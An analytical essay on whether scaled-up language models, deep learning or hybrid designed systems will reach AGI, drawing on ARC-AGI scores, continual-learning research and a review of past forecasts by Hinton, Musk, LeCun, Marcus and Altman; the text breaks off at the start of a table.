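Suppose two programs learn a new card game equally well. The game has a difficulty of 0.6, and each program has priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs 2.9, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 2.9) = 0.2. By this measure, the first is ten times as intelligent. The full version averages the score over many tasks. It measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a solution, which no general procedure can compute, so the formula works as a definition but not as a practical test.

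*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Another objection is practical: an employer wants a doctor who knows medicine, however long she took to learn it. If AGI is defined by the work it can do, as in OpenAI's charter, slow learning matters only if developers can't train the system in some of the necessary skills in advance.

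### Puzzles that training shouldn't help with

Chollet's practical test is a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. A typical puzzle shows three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the left-hand grid has green lines on a black background. The right-hand grid is the same, except that every black area completely enclosed by green is yellow. The solver then gets a new left-hand grid and has to produce the matching right-hand grid, cell by cell.

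Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private, so memorising answers shouldn't work. The rules need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024. They rose to 53.5% in that year's contest through test-time training, in which a program briefly adjusts its weights on the examples it is given before answering.

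The defences didn't last. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer can get round them by training a model on millions of similar puzzles that it has invented, solved and checked itself. After that, little in the private test is new to the model. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a response in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC material, though it doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

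At the other extreme, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Mithil Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It saw only about a thousand puzzles and no internet text. It scored 44% on the public evaluation puzzles, but only 7% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. So deep learning can solve some of these puzzles with very little data, if a person picks the right data and training set-up.

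### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal and has to infer both by trying things, over several levels that build on each other. The private games differ from the public ones so that practice on the public set helps less.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

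level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An AI that matches the baseline on three levels, takes twice as long on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores

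(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 ≈ 47%

An AI that finished only the easy first level of every game, at human speed, would score about 7%. The best model in March scored 0.50%.

| Test | Early score | Score in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, May 2025) | 95.0% (OpenAI's own table) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |

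*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* takes the early ARC-AGI-2 figure from the foundation's leaderboard, while the later figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are more directly comparable because the foundation ran both tests itself. Both times, it used a minimal harness (the software around a model that manages its memory and repeated calls) that let the model carry forward only text it had written. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

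The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. On ARC-AGI-2, the average person scored 60%. The human baseline for actions also leaves out everyone who failed the level.

Even so, Astra's efficiency counts against the claim that trained models can't learn quickly. In the harness with OpenAI's memory features, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

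A sceptic can still object that counting actions measures only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula. It covers the experience a system needs within a game but leaves out its priors, which are everything it brought to the game. Astra may have practised on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't inspect its training data. Astra is also expensive. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while people cost roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Cost is a weak objection in the long run because prices fall, but the doubt about priors is serious.

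### How Chollet and ARC Prize interpret the scores

In a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet said that large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". He and the foundation credit the later progress to reasoning during the test. Base models, which only predict text, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If that explanation is right, the scores show that LLMs can do more than retrieve what they have memorised, but they don't support the view that larger pre-training runs are enough. They support claim 1, that larger versions of today's LLMs will suffice, if that claim includes the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason.

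In March, the foundation also argued that models reason well only where they have plenty of knowledge and where answers could be checked exactly during training. It said human reasoning isn't tied to domain knowledge in this way. This overstates how well people reason outside familiar subjects. In a 1982 experiment, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards to turn over to check a rule. Nearly three quarters succeeded when the rule was about the drinking age, but almost nobody did when the same problem used letters and numbers.

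By September, ARC Prize considered Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that it was AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of real life lacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Mike Knoop, the other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

The foundation had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard here, though it may look that way. Chollet also said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That seems a reasonable standard. Its drawback is that no single ARC test can establish AGI, though any one of them can count against it.

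### Slow learning outside the puzzles

By age 13, a child has heard or read roughly 100 million words. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because Chinchilla could also reproduce far more facts than a child can, and children learn from much besides words. These differences don't fully explain so large a gap, however.

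Language models learn slowly partly because of how developers train them. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, teams trained language models on at most 100 million words. On the organisers' tests, which focused heavily on grammar, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions of words. Developers with access to trillions of words have had little reason to use fewer.

Ilya Sutskever worries more about how well models generalise from their training than about how much training they need. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that they generalise dramatically worse than people, and offered this as an explanation for why models score well on tests but disappoint in practical use. His example was a model that fixes a bug and introduces another, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He compared today's models to a more extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming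 for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Most people would expect a better career for a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well.

He calls the present an age of research, and this is the main problem he wants research to solve. He also described a superintelligence as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns whichever job they take.

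### Why training stops

Fast learning within a single game doesn't answer the other complaint, that systems stop learning. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether models can reuse the rules they infer from ARC puzzles, explains that "skill acquisition" in Chollet's tests happens within a task and doesn't involve learning over months. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as a system's ability "to keep improving throughout its existence", which most LLMs lack.

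Developers could leave training switched on, but new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 1, and has learned that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It then trains on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 0. Training lowers w₁ to 0 but doesn't change w₂, because its input is 0. The model now gets the new fact right, but its answer for (1, 1) has dropped from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would get both right, and training on the two examples together would find them. Mixing old examples with new ones is the usual remedy, but it becomes expensive when the old examples are most of the internet.

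Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 on a network that learned to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early in the series to 77% at the 2,000th pair, roughly what a network without middle layers achieves. The team prevented this by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values. This is a small change to ordinary deep learning, so the result suggests that the problem does not rule out claim 2, that deep learning will suffice with new methods.

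Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that the world is too big for anyone to put all the necessary knowledge into a system beforehand. Workers become useful by learning about their own clients, colleagues and tools, which no training set could have covered. He wants agents that learn from everything they do, with no separate training phase. He also regards catastrophic forgetting as a form of bad generalisation, and said that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well.

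Patel made an economic version of this argument in *What are we scaling?* (December 2025). AI companies pay for huge numbers of practice tasks to teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He described a biologist whose work includes spotting a type of immune cell on slides, which an AI researcher told her was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a human assistant doesn't need a special training run for every small part of the job. He guessed that models might take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do.

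The dilemma isn't conclusive, because a company might pay for Excel lessons just to earn money this year. But it shows that the laboratories' spending is poor evidence that they expect good continual learning soon.

### Byrnes on imitation

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who is a research fellow at Astera, argues that a model can't pick up continual learning by copying people who have it. His example in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* is a transformer that watches another network learn the video game Breakout:

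1. The player changes its weights as it plays, and over a million steps it goes from random moves to expert ones.
2. The transformer learns to predict the player's next move, and its developers then freeze its weights.
3. To keep imitating the player as it improves, the transformer would have to work out what millions of weight changes do to a different network, without changing any weights of its own.
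4. No practical transformer can do this, so it can copy the player at a given stage but can't copy its learning.

Likewise, Byrnes thinks an LLM can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the learning that changes him in between. He grants that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could imitate that learning by considering every possible program, including the one the learner uses.

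His critics in the comments concentrated on step 4, arguing that a model can write notes to itself and so doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass through the network. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which an LLM is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, the text it can take in at once. He predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. To follow a sentence about eigenvectors, he argues, it must already understand matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, but each pass has only a fixed number of layers in which to build these ideas from nothing. Notes wouldn't help, in his view, because the model would read them with the same network, which was never trained on linear algebra.

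One commenter answered that the notes carry results from the last layers back to the first, so the next pass could build on a good enough explanation. This is right in theory, since William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that transformers can carry out any computation whose length is a fixed power of the input's length if they write out enough intermediate steps. Byrnes accepts that an LLM could follow such steps mechanically, but he doesn't think real models would understand new ideas that way. The dispute is therefore about what models will learn in training, and arguments about layers can't settle it.

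There is some evidence on each side. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on the learning histories of other programs. It then improved at new toy tasks while its weights were frozen. Byrnes is wary of taking this result at face value, and the tasks were far simpler than a new branch of mathematics. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a dictionary and some sample sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, using other models, that almost all the benefit came from the book's sample translations and very little from its explanations of grammar. Their finding weakens the evidence that models can learn from a textbook, as Byrnes would expect.

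He also wrote that LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks in mathematics. That may need updating. *AI #196* (2026), a weekly newsletter, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The account is second-hand, and a proof can be extremely long without containing a new concept. But if mathematicians find new ideas in this proof that came from the model, Byrnes's observation will no longer hold.

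Byrnes's conclusion is narrower than his title might suggest. He says he isn't arguing that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence, and he expects someone to eventually write a real continual learner using gradient descent or something like it. His position is compatible with claims 2 and 3. His argument counts against only claim 1, and only if AGI needs continual learning.

### Ways to manage without it

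Models can already do some learning after training by using notes and outside memory. In one set of ARC-AGI-3 games, the foundation let Astra write and save its own programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one that predicted the guards' patrols, and it checked those predictions against what happened. Each program built on the earlier ones, and none of this required changing Astra's weights.

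Byrnes compares relying on a database to handing a man from 30,000 BC a thousand textbooks and asking him to design a laser scanner. The man could look up any fact but wouldn't understand it. This is a good objection for jobs that need wholly new concepts, but a much weaker one when an LLM that already understands accounting only has to remember how one client files invoices. Most jobs involve more learning of such details than of wholly new concepts.

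Companies can also retrain their models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had replaced it with version 6.2 by early December. A new version can learn from millions of users at once, which no employee can do. But *AI #197* (2026), from the same newsletter, judged 6.2 more intelligent but worse in many practical ways. This is one user's opinion, though it fits the general difficulty of adding abilities without damaging old ones. Retraining is also a poor way to teach a model a client's secrets, because other clients use the same model.

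Continuing to train a model on new material can teach it surprisingly little. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a model on short passages that it could no longer see. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages and 33.5% afterwards. When the model learned to write its own study notes and trained on those as well, the figure rose to 47.0%. As it trained on more passages, it began to forget the earlier ones.

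The most ambitious reply is that a model with broad enough training has little left to learn. The best argument for it comes from Byrnes himself. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of reading day and night, could finish an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. One of his critics added that this might be enough to automate AI research, where plenty of progress needs no new concepts. The automated researchers could then work on continual learning. Patel finds it odd to expect that from researchers who lack a child's ability to learn, but a system doesn't need an ability to design a machine that has it, just as Deep Blue's programmers didn't need to be able to beat Kasparov to build a machine that could.

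### Learning after deployment

Researchers have recently tried to make a model's weights change during use. At the end of December 2025, Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported on a model with three billion weights that keeps training on a text as it reads. With 128,000 tokens of context, it ran 2.7 times faster than a standard transformer and predicted text about as well. But it was much worse at finding a specific detail in what it had read, because it had compressed the text and lost some details, much as a person does.

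In February 2026, Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which one network turns a document into a small set of extra weights for another. This is almost instant and doesn't need the usual training run. In a test of finding one planted fact, it achieved nearly perfect accuracy on documents more than four times as long as the model's context window. Byrnes's standard is that new knowledge should keep building on earlier new knowledge, which is far more than recalling a planted fact. When a commenter raised Doc-to-LoRA, he replied that it was a cool idea but didn't meet that standard.

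Idan Shenfeld and colleagues came closer to continual learning in January 2026. Their model first answers with a worked example in its prompt, then trains itself to give the same answers without the example. It learned three skills in a row this way without losing the earlier ones, but people learn many more than that in the first month of a job.

These experiments measure retention better than growth. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained in a talk that people in the field discuss how smart agents are but hardly ever how much they learn. A better test would give a system months of connected work in an unfamiliar field, alongside new human recruits, and compare it with a copy that loses its memory every evening. The difference between the two copies would measure how much the system gained from experience. Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra would be an even purer test,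 but removing the subject from the training data would be very hard because so much of physics and computing uses it.

If a model with frozen weights kept improving at the recruits' pace and could use concepts that were missing from its training, Byrnes would be wrong, and one of the most serious objections to claim 1 would fail. If it levelled off while a network with changing weights kept learning, the result would favour claim 2. If both levelled off, the case for claim 4, that people have to design some of the missing parts, would be stronger, although another learning method could still work.

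## How have each side's predictions fared?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", since deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Gary Marcus began his 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, with this forecast and pointed out that machines had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton later told The New York Times that he had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

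People often defend failed forecasts about AI by saying the direction was right, and sometimes it was. But a forecast of direction is much harder to prove wrong than one with a date and a definite outcome. Predictions are most informative when forecasters write down in advance what would count as being wrong.

### The believers' dates

In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in Austin, with a few cars and an employee in each passenger seat. Musk's forecasts were badly wrong about date and scale, but Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, though only in certain areas.

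Musk's dates for AGI have moved too. In May 2022 he said he would be surprised if it hadn't arrived by 2029. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a bet, which he didn't take up. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human "next year, within two years". In January 2026 he expected it by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, so his outer limit was still almost two years away.

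In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). The statement gave no date for AGI, so it can't yet have failed. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported rumours that OpenAI already had AGI, and Altman asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

He did give a date for a smaller prediction, writing that in 2025 the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. This was roughly right for programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025, though that is Anthropic's own figure. The effect is less obvious across the economy. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that only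 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on profits.

In March 2026, Altman told students he bet there was another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs, the older recurrent networks for language. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, takes him to mean that the transformer isn't the final form. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, calls the remark a retreat from the January 2025 statement. But a reader who had watched the whole talk objected in a comment on Marcus's site that Altman never called the new architecture necessary for AGI. According to the reader, Altman predicted AGI within two years and expected AGI to help find the new architecture.

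If the reader is right, the two statements are compatible, because someone can know one way to build something and still expect a better one. Marcus also misquoted the earlier statement, leaving out the word "confident". His list of insiders who no longer support scaling includes Yann LeCun, who never supported it.

### What sceptics thought machines would not do

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this, because everybody knows it. ChatGPT came out ten months later and could usually answer questions about such situations. Most of its training text was older than the interview, so it hadn't simply read LeCun's explanation.

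The example was narrow, but LeCun had chosen it to illustrate a general limit. He underestimated how many facts a model can infer from text that never states them outright. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun (2026) recalls his surprise that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, after he had spent at least ten years working on video prediction.

In May 2024, Yann LeCun said that LLMs "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", according to PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head*. Four months later, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Models now solve research-level mathematics problems, which is hard to describe as anything but reasoning. LeCun's remark about housework has held up much better. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he complained that no system learns to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in one attempt, as a ten-year-old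 does.

Scott Alexander (2022) responded to Marcus's lists of mistakes in *My Bet* by describing a cycle in which Marcus finds trivial tasks that a model fails, a bigger model then does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that developers had fixed some of his examples but none of the general problems, such as physical and social reasoning. But he conceded, in a passage that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly.

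Alexander was right about the examples, and Marcus was right that fixing examples doesn't prove that a problem has gone. But the claim that "the general problem remains" can't be proved wrong, since a system that fails one question in a thousand still has the problem. A fairer test would be to write new questions after each model's release and track the failure rate. A fall from 50% to 5% would then count as progress, even if the remaining failures looked just as silly.

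Alexander also bet on his view, predicting that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five elaborate scenes right, in ten attempts at each. He claimed victory too early, in 2022, and withdrew the claim, but he won the bet in 2025 with images from OpenAI's GPT-4o. His post was titled "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs", but his win doesn't show that size was the cause, because GPT-4o made images by a different method from the generator he had been discussing.

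Some people who expected slow progress set equally definite terms. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one of a list of milestones would occur by January 2026. The milestones included a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam and a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware. By February 2025, the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning.

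### Three walls

Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was more cautious than its title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better at all three. Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that the method "may well be approaching a wall", which he said he had anticipated in 2012.

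He has since described the essay differently, telling Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim is safer, because nobody can refute it until AGI exists. The original essay also warned of diminishing returns in the near future, which people could check against later models.

*Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) covers two further episodes. In late 2024, news reports suggested that making models bigger was yielding diminishing returns, and many articles then declared that AI progress had hit a wall. In August 2025, GPT-5 disappointed many users, and New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown. Marcus had predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, as R&D World notes, and he was right about its reception.

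Three measurements allow a comparison:

| Measure | March 2023 | Around the reports of late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 142.3 (o1) | 150 (GPT-5) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | 214 minutes (GPT-5) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
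| FrontierMath Tier 4 | No test yet | No test yet | About 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its index by assuming that a model's score on each one is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The units are arbitrary, but the rate of change is informative. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Journalists were therefore writing about a wall roughly seven months into an acceleration. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra the index rose by about 16 points a year, at least as fast as before.

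METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. If this horizon doubles every d days, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(365/d)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. The first implies 17-fold growth in a year and the second less than fourfold, so an extrapolation depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

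METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on an earlier set of tasks and 214 minutes on a later one. The 50% success standard is also lenient. At 80%, GPT-5's horizon on the earlier set was only about 25 minutes.

Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of problems that mathematicians wrote to be as hard as research. The top score rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. The first was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on a corrected set of 43, after Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original 50 had been impossible to score on, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only two or three of the remaining 29, or about 9%, so the corrections explain very little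 of the rise. A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems.

All three measures cover tasks that a computer can present and somebody can grade. On these tasks, the second and third walls did not stop progress.

### A table of predictions

| Who and when | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | How clear is the test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Missed | Fairly clear |
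| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself across the US by the end of 2017 | Missed | Very clear |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed | Very clear |
| LeCun, January 2022 | Text can't teach a model that an object moves with its table | Wrong within about a year | Clear but narrow |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may be near diminishing returns | Wrong about deep learning as a whole, partly right about pre-training | Unclear ("may") |
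| Alexander, June 2022 | Image generators will get three of five complex scenes right by June 2025 | Correct | Very clear |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any human in 2025, or within two years | Missed | Fairly clear |
| Press, late 2024 | AI progress has hit a wall | Wrong on the index and time horizons | Unclear, because few articles named a measure |
| Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | AI will or won't do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open | Clear, with judges |
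| Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Open | Unclear, with no date |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may materially change companies' output in 2025 | Partly correct, mainly in programming | Unclear ("may") |
| Press, August 2025 | GPT-5's gains suggest a slowdown | Wrong on the index so far | Fairly clear |
| Altman, March 2026 | Another architecture remains to be found | Open | Unclear, with no date |

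Believers have been most wrong about dates, especially for machines in the physical world, while sceptics have been most wrong when they said a model would never do some particular thing on a screen. Counting hits and misses would be pointless because these predictions are not a random sample, and people remember the embarrassing ones.

### The bet that is still open

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the best-specified test between the two sides, a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if, by the end of 2027, AI systems can do eight of ten tasks in the opinion of judges both men accept. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The judges may allow about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, but ten completely separate systems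 would not count.

Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus pays only $2,000. If p is Brundage's chance of winning, he breaks even when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

which gives p = 91%. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at just 17% in January 2025. At that probability he would lose about $16,000 on average. (Both men promised to donate their stake whatever happens, so the odds are mostly a statement of confidence.)

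Three of the ten tasks require a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if AI does all the other seven, Brundage needs it to do at least one of these. Very few people could do any of the three, so Marcus could win even if a system could do nearly all ordinary intellectual work. A win for Brundage would be much stronger evidence about AGI than a win for Marcus, although the two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

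### What still fails

Household tasks are still very hard for robots. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 long chores in a realistic simulation, and the winning team, Ilia Larchenko and colleagues, scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. That result is a year old, and robots have probably improved since. In October 2026, ten years after Musk promised that a car would drive itself across the US, LeCun pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions.

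Reliability lags behind peak ability. In 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told an interviewer that models were superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some very basic ones, R&D World reported. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* noted that a person had still needed to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

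The most interesting failure is in open-ended research, which believers hope to automate next. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they fit a pattern in which models do best when someone else has already defined a good answer.

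### What caused the gains?

None of the three measures separates the effect of larger models from the effects of better training, longer reasoning or tools, and all four changed at once. The distinction matters for the five claims, so it helps to look at cases where some of these factors stayed fixed.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest example of a model improving without getting bigger. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%, though pre-training had made this gain possible.

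In February 2025 OpenAI released Orion, the model behind much of the pessimism in late 2024, as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model and was not specially trained to reason at length. OpenAI reported that it scored 36.7% on AIME, against 9.3% for its predecessor GPT-4o, so greater scale had helped a good deal. But o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 87.3%. Epoch later estimated that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 was not an attempt to scale up pre-training, and the disappointment over it was poor evidence about scaling.

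There may be no single answer to what percentage of the progress came from each source. Suppose an old model solves 10 problems out of 100. A larger version solves 20, the old model with reinforcement learning solves 40, and the larger model with reinforcement learning solves 80. Counting size first credits it with 10 of the 70 additional problems and reinforcement learning with 60, while counting reinforcement learning first credits it with 30 and size with 40. Brockman described this kind of interaction when he said that better pre-training makes all the later steps easier.

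Believers count the gains as a success for machine learning. That is reasonable for claims 2 and 3, that deep learning or some form of machine learning will suffice, because reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning and adjusts the same networks by gradient descent. The gains don't prove that either will suffice, but each ability a network acquires this way can be ruled out as something networks can never learn.

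Marcus counts the same history as a failure for pure scaling, the idea that more text and bigger models would be enough. That is how people understood claim 1 around 2020, and the evidence largely supports him. If pre-training alone had kept producing large enough gains, the companies would have had little reason to change their methods. Marcus calls himself "modestly bullish on AGI" in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to*, but he is not bullish on LLMs.

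Today's version of claim 1, which includes reinforcement learning, has done much better than the earlier version, but a believer who adopted it only after 2024 shouldn't get credit for the prediction. Similarly, Marcus's title said that deep learning was hitting a wall, so he can't defend it by pointing to pre-training alone. Tools complicate both accounts because people designed the calculator or code interpreter that a model calls. Marcus regards this as support for claim 4.

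### Lovely's relay of S-curves

Lovely explains why people can be right that a technique has hit a wall but wrong that the field has. Gains from any one idea follow an S-curve, coming slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. But researchers keep finding new ideas, and the combined gains form a smooth exponential. His main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Engineers repeatedly exhausted one way of making chips and moved to the next.

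Marcus draws the opposite lesson from the same law, that such trends end. Lovely grants that the doubling now takes about three years. This reduces growth over a decade from 32-fold to about tenfold, so growth has slowed seriously but has not stopped.

The idea that new techniques take over as old ones level off describes 2024 well, but it doesn't explain exponential growth. If successive techniques each add 1 unit of ability, the total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, and percentage growth keeps falling. To get close to doubling, they have to add 1, 2, 4 and 8, for totals of 1, 3, 7 and 15. Each new technique must therefore be about twice as valuable as the last and arrive on time, and S-curves don't guarantee either.

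Hindsight is also a risk, because anyone can name the technique that ended a plateau once it is over. In November 2024, Lovely himself expected progress to continue more slowly, although o1 was already out and he saw that it might offer a way forward. He did not foresee how fast progress would be. On the other hand, he wrote the present essay about a year before publishing it in December 2026, and the trend continued in between. That is a modest success, although he might not have published the essay if progress had stalled.

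His claim that the curve is steady and steep on "basically any measure" is too strong. The METR study he cites, by Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, includes Tesla's self-driving software, which was improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year, far more slowly than models were improving at software tasks.

The relay theory would be better if its proponents specified a result that would count against it. Epoch's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. A gain of fewer than five points in the next twelve months, while spending on AI kept growing, would count as a wall, even if somebody found another S-curve the year after.

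## How would machine learning fit inside a larger designed system?

Claim 4, that AGI will need parts people design as well as parts that learn, is hard to judge until someone specifies what the designed parts would do. Researchers have proposed at least five kinds of system, which differ greatly in how much people would design.

| Design | What the learned parts do | What people design | What passes between the parts |
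| --- | --- | --- | --- |
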